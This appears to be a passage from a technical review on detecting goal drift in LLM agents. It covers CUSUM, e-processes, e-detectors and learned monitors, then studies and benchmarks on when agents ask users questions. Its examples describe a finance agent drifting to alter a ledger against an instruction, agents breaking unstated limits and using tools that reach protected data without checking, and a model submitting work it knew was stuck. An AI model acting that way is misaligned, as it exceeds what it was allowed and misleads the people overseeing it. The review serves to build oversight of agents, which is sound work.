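Healthy behaviour can also vary within a run. Suppose the finance agent spends 150 steps collecting figures and then 50 explaining the large changes, and the judge flags 2% of steps in the first phase and 14.8% in the second. The average is still 5.2%. A CUSUM designed for that average, with a threshold of 6.9, would raise a false alarm in about a quarter of healthy runs, nearly always during the last 50 steps. If the flag rate were 5.2% throughout, it would do so in about 4% of them.

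Calibrating on complete runs would prevent these false alarms, because the recorded maxima would include the last 50 steps. But the higher threshold would delay detection during the first 150 steps, where it isn't needed. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, acknowledge this weakness of a single threshold and suggest a separate one for each step. For an agent, the phase of the task is probably a better guide than the step number, since one run may reach the explanations at step 90 and another at step 150.

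The detector can use a different healthy flag rate in each phase and still add up the log-likelihood ratios across phases. A flag would add 3.3 to the total while the agent collects figures but only 1.3 while it explains them. The software should take the phase from the task plan rather than infer it from the agent's recent behaviour. Otherwise the detector might treat thirty steps of invoice tracing as a new phase with its own healthy flag rate.

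### E-processes and Ville's inequality

An e-process controls false alarms without a record of past maxima. It is a running measure of evidence that is never negative and, while the agent is healthy, has an expected value of at most 1 no matter when monitoring stops. Statisticians often explain it as the fortune of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets at every step that something is wrong with the agent. The odds are set so that no strategy makes money on average while the agent is healthy, which makes a large fortune evidence of a problem.

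The product of the judge's likelihood ratios is a simple example. It starts at 1, and each flagged step multiplies it by 10.5 and each unflagged step by 0.48. In healthy work, the multiplier averages 1 per step.

A result known as Ville's inequality turns this into a limit on false alarms. Suppose an agent stops to ask when the evidence *E* first reaches 1/*α*, and otherwise works to the end of the run. Let *τ* be the step at which it stops in either case. In a healthy run, *E* is at least 1/*α* at step *τ* if there was an alarm, and at least zero if there was not. Therefore

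1 ≥ expected value of *E* at step *τ* ≥ (1/*α*) × P(alarm)

and so P(alarm) ≤ *α*. A threshold of 20 limits false alarms to 5% of healthy runs, however long the runs are.

Ordinary significance tests do not have this property, because they assume the amount of data is fixed in advance. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, note that someone who keeps checking a p-value as data arrive will eventually reject a true hypothesis. *Who Drifted* (2026) compared the two kinds of test for detecting changes in the judge itself, such as a shift to more lenient verdicts. A repeated z-test, a common method in industry, raised false alarms in 75% of the unchanged data streams from one dataset and 67% from another. An e-process did so in about 3%, and still detected each type of change at least 83% of the time. The experiment also illustrates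 that a judge's flag rates can become outdated, for instance when its provider updates the model.

The designer of an e-process needs only an upper limit on the flag rate in healthy work, not the exact rate. If the judge flags 4% of healthy steps instead of 5.2%, the average multiplier is 0.88, which is below 1, so the guarantee still holds. A cautious designer could assume a limit of 10%, so that a flag multiplies the evidence by 5.5 and an unflagged step multiplies it by 0.50. The information rate would then fall from 0.96 to 0.62, and the delay for a CUSUM with a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 would rise from about 7 steps to about 11.

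The limit has to hold at every step, whatever happened at earlier steps. If the judge flags half of the healthy steps that follow a flag, the original multipliers average 5.5 at those steps and the guarantee no longer applies. Recorded runs can help in choosing a reasonable limit, but they cannot prove it will hold for the next task.

### E-valuator

E-valuator (Sadhuka et al., December 2025) learns the evidence from finished runs, so it does not have to assume a limit. It needs a verifier (a model that scores the run after each step) and a few hundred runs labelled as successes or failures. It divides these labelled runs into two groups.

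It uses the first group to fit a simple classifier for each step, which estimates the chance of failure from all the scores so far. It then divides the estimated odds of failure by the overall odds, which gives a likelihood ratio by Bayes' theorem. If a quarter of all runs fail and the classifier estimates a 75% chance of failure, the odds have risen from 1/3 to 3, so the ratio is 9.

These ratios are estimates. If they were exact, they would form an e-process and the threshold could be 1/*α*. E-valuator instead computes the highest ratio in each successful run of the second group and uses the stricter calibration rule to set the threshold from those values. This rule keeps the sum of the target rate and the chance of a bad calibration set within the user's limit. A 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs in the second group.

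Sadhuka and colleagues tested the method on six datasets of mathematics and question-answering tasks. The table gives results for HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The limit on the share of successful runs stopped was set at 40%.

| Method | Successful runs stopped | Failed runs caught |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm when the verifier's estimated chance of success falls below 40% | 60% | 84% |
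| Estimated ratios with a threshold based on Ville's inequality | 41% | 84% |
| Verifier's scores with a calibrated threshold | 12% | 36% |
| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |

E-valuator caught the most failed runs among the methods that stayed within the false-alarm limit. A limit of 40% would be far too high for interrupting a user, although it might be acceptable for automatically restarting runs that use little compute. On mathematics problems, stopping runs early with E-valuator preserved 86% of the model's original accuracy while using 84% of the tokens.

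Schirmer and colleagues found a smaller advantage when they compared E-valuator with a single calibrated threshold on the verifier's latest score, in tests on mathematics problems and harmful conversations. The single threshold caught a similar share of failures overall and raised its alarms earlier, about halfway through incorrect mathematical solutions. The speed comparison counts only the failures each method caught, so a method that also catches harder cases can look slower.

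The two teams used different verifiers, which may explain the disagreement. If the latest score already summarises the run well, combining it with earlier scores adds little. Schirmer and colleagues also confirmed that relying on estimated ratios without calibration is risky. On the mathematics problems, the version with a threshold of 1/*α* exceeded its false-alarm limits of 5% and 10% for one of the two models.

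### Learn then Bet

*Learn then Bet* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) builds a monitor from readable rules instead of a verifier's scores. A language model first proposes events that software can observe, such as tool errors, repeated actions and file edits. Counting these events over different stretches of a run produces 5,356 yes-or-no conditions. A search program then combines the conditions into rules, and the monitor fires at any step where a rule holds. For example, a rule could hold when the agent repeats an earlier action and the tool call fails.

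The search looks for rules that fire often in failed runs and seldom in successful ones. For each run, it tracks the share of steps so far on which the monitor has fired. It takes the highest share in each successful run and the lowest in each failed run, counting only steps 50 to 500. It then maximises the gap between the two groups, ignoring up to 10% of the successful runs and 60% of the failed ones. The best set had seven rules, which kept the share at or below 0.68 in the remaining successful runs and at or above 0.88 in the remaining failed ones.

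The method sets a reference rate *p* halfway between these values, at 0.78, and bets that the monitor will fire more often than that. The evidence starts at 1, and each step multiplies it by

*e*^(*λX*) / (1 − *p* + *pe*^*λ*)

Here *X* is 1 if the monitor fires and 0 otherwise, and *λ* is the size of the bet, about 0.33. If the monitor fires on a fraction *p* of steps, the average multiplier is 1. The agent stops when the evidence reaches 100.

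Chen and colleagues tested this on SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 bug-fixing tasks, with an agent based on Ministral 3 8B. They learned the rules from 180 runs and evaluated them on the other 120. The monitor stopped 29 of 98 failed runs and 3 of 22 successful ones, a false-positive rate of 13.6%. Stopping these runs saved 34% of the tokens. The success rate rose from 18.3% of all runs without the monitor to 21.6% of the runs the monitor let continue, but the number of solved tasks fell from 22 to 19. With only 22 successful runs, the true false-positive rate could plausibly be anywhere between 3% and 35%.

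The theorem behind the method gives a much looser limit on the false-positive rate than the 1% that a threshold of 100 might suggest, because it also allows for the 10% of successful runs that the search may ignore, for sampling error, and for changes in the learned rules when the training runs change. Only 34 of the training runs were successful, so the allowance for sampling error alone is about 24 percentage points at 90% confidence. The theorem assumes that future runs are exchangeable with the recorded ones within each group (successes and failures), and that leaving out one training run seldom changes the results much. In return, the method can use the same runs for learning and calibration.

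E-valuator and Learn then Bet both test whether a run will fail, not whether its goal has drifted. An agent can fail at a hard task without drifting, and the finance agent could drift by altering the ledger and still deliver a correct report. Both methods could in principle use runs labelled for drift instead, but they would need many examples of runs that drifted and runs that didn't, and no published collection of ordinary runs records which ones drifted.

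### Restarting the evidence

Like a running total that never resets to zero, a plain e-process is slow to detect drift that begins late. With the judge's flag rates, 100 healthy steps lower the logarithm of the evidence to about −58 on average, and it would take about 60 drifted steps just to bring it back to its starting value.

Learn then Bet would recover even more slowly from a quiet start. Each step at which the monitor fires raises the logarithm of the evidence by only 0.063, while each silent step lowers it by 0.26. After 100 silent steps at the start, the monitor would have to fire at more than 400 steps in a row to return the evidence to 1. This matters less for the method's intended use, which is to stop runs that show signs of trouble for most of their length.

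Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2023), in *E-detectors*, solve the problem by starting a new e-process at every step. By step 120 of the finance run, when the drift begins, 120 e-processes are running. The early ones are close to zero, but the newest starts at 1. An e-detector combines them by adding them up or taking the largest.

The version that adds up the e-processes has an average run length of at least its alarm threshold *A*. The proof is the same as the earlier one for the Shiryaev–Roberts rule, except that each e-process may average less than 1 in healthy work, and the bound still holds in that case. The largest e-process never exceeds the sum, so the same bound applies to the version that uses only the largest.

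When every e-process uses the same multipliers, the software has to store only one number. With the judge's multipliers, the sum of the e-processes is the Shiryaev–Roberts statistic, and the largest e-process gives the CUSUM rule. E-detectors extend the guarantee of these rules to signals whose distribution is unknown. For example, Shin and colleagues used a basketball team's winning and losing margins to look for an improvement in the team. They assumed only that the margin never exceeded 80 points and that its average before the change was at most −1. With a guaranteed average run length of 1,000 games, the e-detector found an improvement in the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James returned to the team.

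A judge's score from 0 to 100 would suit the same method, because it too has fixed limits. Raw text is harder to monitor. *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting* (2026) finds that existing e-detectors require data with a specific structure, and relaxes the requirements so that e-detectors can monitor a single stream of unstructured data. Without such a method, a team has to choose its measurements in advance and may miss a kind of drift it did not expect.

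### False alarms per run and between alarms

An average run length alone is a poor guide to when a single run will raise a false alarm. A rule that raised a false alarm at step 1 in half of all healthy runs and at step 2,000 in the other half would have an average run length of about 1,000. *A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (2026) makes the same point and adds explicit limits on false alarms by a given step.

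E-detectors already provide such a limit. Ramdas (2026) proved in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control* that an e-detector with threshold *A* has at most a *t*/*A* chance of a false alarm by step *t*. For a 5% limit in a 200-step run, the threshold is 4,000. This is close to the average run length of 3,900 calculated earlier, but it doesn't require the wait for a false alarm to follow an exponential distribution. If the agent's runs vary in length, their average length in healthy work replaces *t*.

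A plain e-process needs a threshold of only 20 for the same 5% limit, which holds for a run of any length. The table compares the approximate detection delays of the two methods when both use the judge from the finance example.

| Healthy steps before drift | Plain e-process, threshold 20 | E-detector, threshold 4,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 steps | 9 steps |
| 20 | 15 steps | 9 steps |
| 100 | 64 steps | 9 steps |

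The e-detector becomes faster after about ten healthy steps.

A designer can also combine restarts with a false-alarm limit that holds for a run of any length. Shin and colleagues describe a version in which each new e-process starts with a smaller weight, and all the weights add up to at most 1. The weighted sum is then an e-process, so a threshold of 20 again limits false alarms to 5% of healthy runs, but the detection delay grows slowly with the time before drift. If the e-process that starts at step *j* has weight 1/(*j*(*j* + 1)), drift at step 120 takes about 13 steps to detect.

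The methods in this section need different information, and changes in the deployment affect them differently:

| Method | What it guarantees in healthy work | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Calibrated threshold | A limit on the share of runs with a false alarm | New runs resemble the recorded ones, including in length |
| E-process | The same limit, for runs of any length | At every step, the average multiplier is at most 1, whatever happened before |
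| E-detector | A minimum average run length, and a limit on false alarms by any given step | The same condition as for an e-process |

Calibration suits a developer whose agent does similar tasks many times, because the recorded runs show how the signal behaves. An e-process or e-detector suits a new deployment if someone can justify an upper limit on how often healthy work looks suspicious. A developer could also combine the methods by using an e-detector's statistic, so that late drift remains detectable, and calibrating its threshold on healthy runs, as E-valuator does with its estimated ratios.

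Neither kind of guarantee holds when its assumptions fail. *The Premise Is the Problem* (2026) examined models that keep adapting while in use, which makes their data non-exchangeable. A Shiryaev–Roberts e-detector with a threshold of 10,000 raised at least 193 alarms in every run, and 320 in the median run. The guarantee covered only the first false alarm, not the number of alarms after restarts. If an agent asks the user a question at each alarm, a long series of needless questions would suggest that the assumed limit is wrong. The developer should then re-estimate that limit before relying on the detector again.

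## How current agents decide whether to ask

Most current agents decide whether to ask from their own reading of the request, without a change detector. They follow either an explicit rule or habits the model learned in training. Published rules rely on the model's uncertainty, on an estimate of how useful an answer would be, or on training that rewards useful questions. Nearly all were designed for requests that are incomplete from the start, so it is unclear how much they help against drift.

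### Asking when the model is uncertain

The simplest rule is to ask when the model is unsure. CLAM (Kuhn et al., 2023) shows a model examples of ambiguous and clear questions, then has it judge whether a new question is ambiguous. The model asks the user to clarify if the probability it assigns to "ambiguous" passes a threshold.

KnowNo, a method for robots that Ren and colleagues published in the same year, sets the threshold so that it gives a guarantee. A language model lists several next actions and assigns each a probability. The robot discards every action whose probability is below the threshold, acts if exactly one remains, and otherwise asks a person.

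The cutoff comes from conformal prediction, which uses the same ranking argument as the thresholds calibrated on healthy runs. Suppose a designer has 99 recorded tasks with a known right action and sets the cutoff at the tenth-lowest probability the model gave to the right action. If the next task resembles the recorded ones, the robot discards the right action at most 10% of the time.

In the finance example, the agent has to decide whether "quarter" means a calendar or a fiscal quarter. Suppose it drops any reading with a probability below 15%. If the model assigns 80% to calendar and 20% to fiscal, both readings remain and the agent asks. If the probabilities are 95% and 5%, the agent drops the fiscal reading and assumes calendar quarters without asking.

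Designers can also use disagreement among a model's samples to decide when an agent should ask. Zhang and Choi's IntentSim samples several answers a user might give to a clarifying question, and treats disagreement among them as a sign that asking would help. When limited to asking about 10% of cases, it improved performance twice as much as asking about randomly chosen cases.

An agent can be uncertain about a user's preference without knowing whether the answer would change its choice. *CLEAT* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two flights with the same airline that arrive at different times. The agent may not know which airline the user prefers, but only her arrival deadline can decide between the flights. In the paper's tests with Qwen3-4B, a small open model, CLAM raised the score on travel planning from 27% to 46% but lowered it from 49% to 20% on another task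 in the same collection.

### Asking when the answer is worth its price

The value of information is the expected improvement in the outcome from having an answer before acting. Howard set out the idea in 1966. If *y* is the user's answer, *a* is an action and *U*(*a*, *y*) is how good the outcome would be, then

value of asking = Σ *P*(*y*) max *U*(*a*, *y*) − max Σ *P*(*y*) *U*(*a*, *y*)

where the sums run over the possible answers and each maximum is over the available actions. The first term is the expected outcome when the agent hears the answer before choosing, and the second is the best it can expect without the answer. The agent asks if the difference exceeds the price of the question.

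Suppose an agent must choose between calendar and fiscal quarters for a report. Redoing the report takes 60 minutes, and asking takes 5 minutes of the manager's time. If the agent thinks there is a 20% chance the manager meant fiscal quarters, assuming calendar quarters has an expected loss of 12 minutes, so it should ask. At 5%, the expected loss is 3 minutes, so it should go ahead and state its assumption. KnowNo gives the same result as the rule in both cases. The two differ when the agent is evenly split between two date formats and the wrong one takes 2 minutes to fix. KnowNo would ask because both formats pass its cutoff, but the answer would save only 1 minute on average, less than the question takes.

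Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, tested agents that weigh the gain from a question against the effort it demands of the user. The tasks were a guessing game, medical diagnosis, flight booking and online shopping. The agents did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternatives, and up to 1.36 utility points better when questions demanded a lot of effort. A hand-tuned threshold has to be adjusted whenever that effort changes, but these agents already include it in their calculation.

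An agent can be uncertain about things that have nothing to do with the user. Suri and colleagues apply the value of information to the parameters of tool calls. They also separate doubt about what the user specified from doubt about the model's own predictions, according to Wang, Liu and Wang. The user can supply a date missing from a booking request, but she probably can't help if the model is unsure which format the booking tool expects.

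The calculation is only as accurate as the model's probabilities. It also assumes that the agent will make the best use of the answer. *CLEAT* points out that an agent may ignore the answer, so that asking achieves nothing, or misuse it and do worse than if it hadn't asked.

### Searching before asking

An agent could often find the answer itself. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) studies an agent that lacks one requirement, such as the longest delivery time a purchasing manager will accept. In each period, the agent can search old records or continue with work that doesn't depend on the requirement, and it can also send the manager a question.

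The records may not contain the requirement at all, so each failed search makes the next one less promising. If they contain it with probability *p*, and a search then finds it with probability *α*, the chance that the next search succeeds after *k* failures is

*q*(*k*) = *pα*(1 − *α*)^*k* / (1 − *p* + *p*(1 − *α*)^*k*)

In the paper's example, *p* is 0.6 and *α* is 0.5. The first search has a 30% chance of success. The chance falls to 21% after one failure, 8% after three, and 1% after six.

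For an agent with no other work left, the best rule is to search until a certain number of searches have failed, then ask. That number depends on the price of interrupting the manager, measured here in periods of delay to the task:

| Price of the interruption | When the agent should ask |
|---|---|
| Up to 1.5 | At once |
| 3 | After one failed search |
| 8 | After three failed searches |
| 60 | After six failed searches |

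The penalty for asking a question is forty times as large in the last row as in the first, but it justifies only six more searches, because each later failure roughly halves the chance that the next search succeeds. The CUSUM threshold in the finance example also rises slowly, with the logarithm of this penalty.

The agent can keep searching after it asks a question. In the example, it searches whenever the manager is unavailable, stops after five failed searches, and withdraws the question if it finds the answer before the manager replies.

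An agent with other work to do has more reason to ask early, because the answer can arrive while it works. In another example, there is a 50% chance that the records contain the requirement, and one search is enough to find out whether they do. An agent with nothing else to do should search first, but an agent with one unit of work left should ask immediately. The chance that the manager has to answer rises from 50% to 75%, so an agent that asks more often is not necessarily worse at deciding when to ask.

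Wang and colleagues prove that when several agents share one manager, no priority score computed separately for each task can always identify the right question to answer first. In their example, task A is urgent and its answer is probably in the records, while task B is less urgent and its answer is probably not there. With only these two tasks, the manager should answer A's question first. If there is also a third task that only she can resolve, she should answer B's first, because A's agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third task. Answering A's first in that case would raise the total cost by about 4%.

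The proposed policy estimates how much the tasks in each pair would delay each other. Across 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, its average cost was within 0.07% of the optimum and 18% to 31% below that of three common rules. The model assumes that each agent knows how likely a search is to succeed, and that every answer is correct.

This also affects the alarm threshold for drift. If the finance manager supervises several agents, the estimated harm of a needless question should include the delay to the other agents' questions, which a single agent cannot see. Leaving out that delay may be tolerable, because the threshold rises so slowly as the harm increases.

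### Learning from outcomes when to ask

A developer can also train an agent to ask by comparing what happens when it does and when it doesn't. *CLEAT* defines the value of a question as

value = expected score if the agent asks now − expected score if it continues on its own

During training, the software returns to the same point in a task, with the same hidden user goal, and runs several continuations in which the agent asks a question and several in which it continues on its own, though it may still ask something later. A small controller learns the question's value from the difference between the two average scores. In use, the controller picks the question with the highest predicted value and asks it if that value is positive.

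The value of a question changes as the agent learns, because the agent may get better at using answers or at managing without them. The method therefore trains the controller and the agent together. With Qwen3-4B, the method had the highest average score in all ten tests, by up to 13.2 percentage points. The tests covered personal choices, tool use, and requests with missing information or false premises. The method needs simulated users because nobody can return a real user to an earlier point and try again.

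In *Asking What Matters*, Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) first studied which questions an agent should be rewarded for asking. They removed different kinds of information from bug reports, which reduced an agent's success rate from 43.8% to 23.7%. Error messages and similar details appeared to matter most, though the differences between kinds of information were statistically uncertain. To judge whether users could plausibly answer each question, they looked for the answer in the original report.

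They then trained an 8-billion-parameter model to ask relevant, answerable questions. The coding agent solved 36.8% of tasks with this model's questions, the same share as with GPT-5's, although the smaller model asked an average of 3.0 questions per task and GPT-5 asked 5.1. The model asks all its questions before work begins, so this training improves which questions it asks but not when it asks them.

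### How well agents notice gaps

*Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested whether agents ask questions only when information is missing. The researchers shortened 500 bug reports and gave agents either the full or the shortened version. A simulated user had the full report, and the researchers recorded whether the agent asked a question in its first three turns.

With a neutral prompt, Claude Sonnet 4 asked questions about 56% of the shortened reports and 8% of the full ones. When the prompt stressed that questions were critical to success, the figures were 82% and 3%. Llama 3.1 70B, with moderate encouragement, asked questions about 91% of the shortened reports and 95% of the full ones. Whether it asked was therefore almost no guide to whether anything was missing, and changing the threshold could not have helped. Qwen 3 Coder never asked questions under any of the prompts.

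In a separate test where the prompt required the agent to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with full reports. It explored the code first and asked roughly four questions, mostly about things it could not find out on its own. Qwen 3 Coder asked roughly six and got only slightly more information.

LHAW, the benchmark by Pu and colleagues, covers longer tasks. It removes one or two pieces of information from each request, then uses repeated attempts at the task to check whether the missing information matters. The table shows how often five models asked a simulated user questions, and how much being able to ask raised the share of tasks solved in at least one of three attempts, in percentage points.

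| Model | Tool use | Office work | Code repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97%, +32 | 87%, +6.5 | 81%, +22 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73%, +31 | 48%, +7.1 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73%, +32 | 79%, +5.9 | 11%, 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63%, +26 | 18%, +4.8 | 12%, +4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50%, +21 | 32%, +4.2 | 0%, −1 |

On the tool-use tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 gained as much as GPT-5.2 while asking about half as many questions. But on code repair, GPT-5.2 gained far more than the models that seldom asked. A model that asks too much on one kind of task can therefore benefit from asking often on another.

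Agents adjust how often they ask when told how disruptive a question would be. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was beside it and ready to answer, or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Over 300 runs, it asked 266 questions in the first case and 124 in the second. The average partial-credit score rose by 25.6 points in the first case and 16.7 in the second, so the extra 142 questions added only 8.9 points. When the agent asked less, it apparently kept many of the more valuable questions, although nobody had given it a formula for choosing them.

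*HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) is a harder test, with 300 coding and database tasks. Each task's specification is incomplete, ambiguous or contradictory in three to five places. The agent can ask a simulated person, who answers only questions that target one of these gaps. Guessing seldom works, because the researchers kept only tasks that models almost never solved without asking. Each table cell gives the result for database tasks, then for coding tasks.

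| Model | Tasks solved with full information | Tasks solved when it had to ask | Gaps it asked about | Questions that hit a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86%, 67% | 5%, 2% | 14%, 24% | 55%, 57% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86%, 67% | 17%, 1% | 23%, 27% | 54%, 52% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89%, 85% | 35%, 5% | 59%, 36% | 36%, 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91%, 69% | 39%, 9% | 61%, 35% | 54%, 26% |

The drop in solved tasks is partly due to strict scoring. An agent with a 61% chance of resolving each gap would resolve every gap in an average task only about 15% of the time. The share of gaps found is a fairer measure, and on coding tasks every model found less than 40%.

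Many gaps become visible only once the agent starts work. When the researchers let Claude Opus 4.6 read the database tasks but not explore the databases, the share of gaps it found fell from 61% to 11%. An agent that asked all its questions at the start would therefore miss most of them. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because both conflicting statements often appear in the request.

Trinh and colleagues also trained Qwen3 32B to ask better questions. The model received 0.3 points for each question that found a gap, lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, and received a final reward equal to the share of gaps it had found. With these rewards, a question in an average task is worth asking if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding a new gap. A designer who values the user's attention more could raise the penalty. After training, the model found a larger share of the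 gaps, asked a larger share of useful questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also helped with coding, and vice versa, which suggests that the model had learned something general about when to ask.

### When the missing information is a limit

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and two versions of DeepSeek V4 from the summer of 2026. They made six incomplete or ambiguous versions of each of 48 tasks and ran five models with four harnesses, the software that manages an agent's context and tools. A run succeeded only if the agent finished the task and obeyed every limit in the original instructions, including any the researchers had removed.

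Nobody answered the agents' questions in these runs, so the researchers estimated the benefit of an answer. They assigned each run in which the agent asked a question the same agent's success rate with complete instructions. Each row of the table covers 2,880 runs.

| What the instructions lacked | Finished the task | Obeyed the limits | Succeeded | Estimated gain from answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
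| Nothing | 77% | 99% | 77% | – |
| The goal | 14% | 93% | 13% | 24 |
| Context, such as the data source | 21% | 92% | 19% | 10 |
| The limits | 78% | 5% | 0% | 3 |

Agents usually get stuck when their instructions omit the goal, and they sometimes ask for it. When the instructions omit the limits, agents finish as often as they do with complete instructions but break those limits along the way. By a rough estimate, agents ask 30% of the time when the goal is missing and 4% of the time when the limits are missing. These rates come from dividing the estimated gain by the success rate with complete instructions. Agents rarely checked whether they were allowed to use tools that gave access to protected data, even though a careful agent could not always have known that these tools were forbidden.

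The harness affected the asking rate at least as much as the model did. Averaged over the six kinds of incomplete task, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in the NullClaw harness and in 8.5% to 10.7% of runs in the other three. Developers who measure a model's asking rate in one harness should therefore measure it again in another.

An agent's work can also look sound when the request is missing information. Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, removed details such as time periods and technical terms from questions to agents that search the literature and write long reports. The reports met the users' needs less well, but their citations supported the claims about as reliably as before, so a judge that checked only the citations would have missed the problem. The agents often failed to notice that anything was missing, and when they did notice, they often filled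 the gap with assumptions from their training instead of asking.

### Unprompted questions in practice

Gulati and colleagues supplemented their experiments on late answers with 300 sessions in which agents could decide for themselves when to ask. Three models each worked through 100 sessions of simulated office tasks with information missing:

| Model | Sessions with a question | Average point of the first question |
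|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 52% | 43% of the way through |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 23% | 50% of the way through |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0% | – |

Gulati and colleagues conclude that no model asks at the right time, because answers about the goal lose most of their value early in a run. But that early loss appeared mainly on a different benchmark, and their experiment showed no clear effect of timing on these office tasks. The HiL-Bench results suggest that agents may also ask late because they discover the gap only after they have started working.

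Asking rates also depend heavily on the setup, which includes the model's prompt, tools and tasks. In Pu and colleagues' tests on the same office benchmark, these three models asked in 87%, 79% and 32% of runs. The two studies selected different tasks and gave different instructions, and either could explain the difference.

Anthropic analyzed about 500,000 interactive sessions from real use of Claude Code. As tasks become more complex, Claude stops to ask more often than users interrupt it. It asks more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Anthropic takes this as a sign that Claude has some sense of its own uncertainty, but adds that Claude may ask at the wrong moments or unnecessarily, and that product features such as a planning mode may affect the figures.

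The reasons for stopping are more informative about drift:

| Why Claude stopped | Share | Why users interrupted | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| To let the user choose between approaches | 35% | To correct Claude or fill in technical details | 32% |
| To collect test results or other diagnostics | 21% | Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much | 17% |
| To clarify a vague request | 13% | They had enough help to continue alone | 7% |
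| To request credentials or access | 12% | They wanted to take the next step themselves | 7% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% | To change the requirements | 5% |

Claude's common reasons for stopping don't include a suspicion that its work has drifted from the goal, although a request for approval could reveal drift by chance. But users often interrupt Claude to correct it or because it is doing too much, and some of these cases may involve drift. Claude sorted the reasons into categories that are too broad to show how many do.

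### Why a drifted agent may not ask

An agent can detect that a request is missing information, but after its goal drifts, it may have no uncertainty about the new one. When the finance agent is about to correct the ledger, KnowNo would therefore find only one likely action and let the agent proceed.

The value of information has the same weakness, because the agent multiplies the possible harm by its own estimate of the chance that it is wrong. Suppose an unwanted correction would do 8 hours of harm. If the agent thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the manager would object, it values a question at about half a minute, far less than the 5 minutes that asking takes. Greater possible harm does little to make the agent ask if it is sure enough of its goal.

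An outside signal can give a better estimate of the probability of drift. In the finance example, that probability is 9% after one flag from the judge, so a question before the same correction is worth about 43 minutes. A detector can therefore estimate how likely drift is, and the agent can use a value-of-information rule to decide whether that justifies a question.

No experiment has measured how often agents ask after they have drifted. The nearest figure is from *AM-Bench*, where agents asked in roughly 4% of runs with missing limits. An agent whose summary has dropped the rule about the ledger is in much the same position. The failures in HiL-Bench also suggest that agents with wrong beliefs seldom ask. On database tasks, between 76% and 88% of the GPT models' reasoning failures came from applying a wrong belief, and giving them a way to ask changed this very little.

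Even when an agent has doubts, it does not always ask. In 45% of the cases that Trinh and colleagues classified as alignment failures, Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledged in its reasoning that it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. A rule that forces a pause at a threshold could fix this, but better estimates of uncertainty would not.

Ambiguity and drift differ less when the original instruction is still in the context. An agent about to write to the ledger can then compare that action with the rule against it, much as it would notice two contradictory requirements. Like an explicit check, this comparison could catch a sudden breach of a stated limit, but probably not the invoice tracing that comes before it.

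Training on outcomes might also work for drift, because *CLEAT* measures what a question achieves, regardless of the agent's uncertainty. If the training included drifted runs, the comparison would show that asking a question at that point improves the result. The controller would still have to recognise drift from the run's history, so it would need a signal much like the one a drift detector uses. None of the benchmarks the researchers used was designed to include drift.

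In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and colleagues studied how often an agent has to ask. Their agent acts over many rounds, can make an irreparable mistake in any of them, and can ask a mentor what to do. It must avoid catastrophe in every round, so small risks accumulate. An agent that is 99% safe at each step has a 13% chance of getting through 200 steps. They proved that, in general, an agent must keep asking in a constant share of rounds, however long it runs, or catastrophe is nearly certain. But if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn, the agent can ask in a share of rounds that falls towards zero and still do almost as well as the mentor.

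The favourable result depends on the agent keeping and applying what it has learned, which it fails to do when it drifts. If the manager tells the agent at step 20 not to write to the ledger and a summary omits her instruction at step 100, the agent needs to ask again but has no reason to think so. If drift begins once in every 200 healthy steps, the agent will need to ask roughly that often, however well it has learned her wishes.

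## What to ask and do once the alarm sounds

An alarm shows that the drift signal has changed, but not why. The agent may have a new goal, or it may have reached an awkward file or a broken tool. Its software can show the agent the original instruction again, run a deterministic check, consult a judge, return to an earlier step, or ask the user. Each response usually needs more computing or attention, or loses more work, than the one before, so it makes sense to try them in that order. If the agent is about to do something irreversible, it should stay paused until the cause is clear.

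### Rereading the instruction

Rereading the user's request takes almost no computing. The software should insert the user's own words from a stored copy, because a summary may have left out the part that matters. In Ying and colleagues' experiments, some agents broke limits that were missing from their context, but they never did so after the researchers put those limits back.

An agent can read the instruction correctly and still copy its own recent behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* names this copying as the main cause of drift in earlier experiments. An agent with five steps of invoice tracing in its context may therefore take a sixth. The software should monitor what the agent does next, even if the agent writes that it is back on track.

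The original instruction may also be out of date. Zhang and colleagues, who created IntentFlux, built StateForge to keep a list of the requirements still in force. After each user message, a model adds, replaces or deletes requirements, and deletes any conclusion that depended on a deleted requirement. The software then places the list just before the user's latest message.

On 125 tasks, StateForge raised the mean score of Qwen3.5-122B from 0.367 to 0.467. Two methods that only compress the conversation scored 0.354 and 0.392. With a perfect list of requirements, the model scored 0.549, so mistakes in StateForge's list explain part of the remaining loss. In a separate comparison, Zhang and colleagues found no clear difference between StateForge and a plain recap that used as many model calls and tokens. The benefit may therefore come from restating the requirements in any form.

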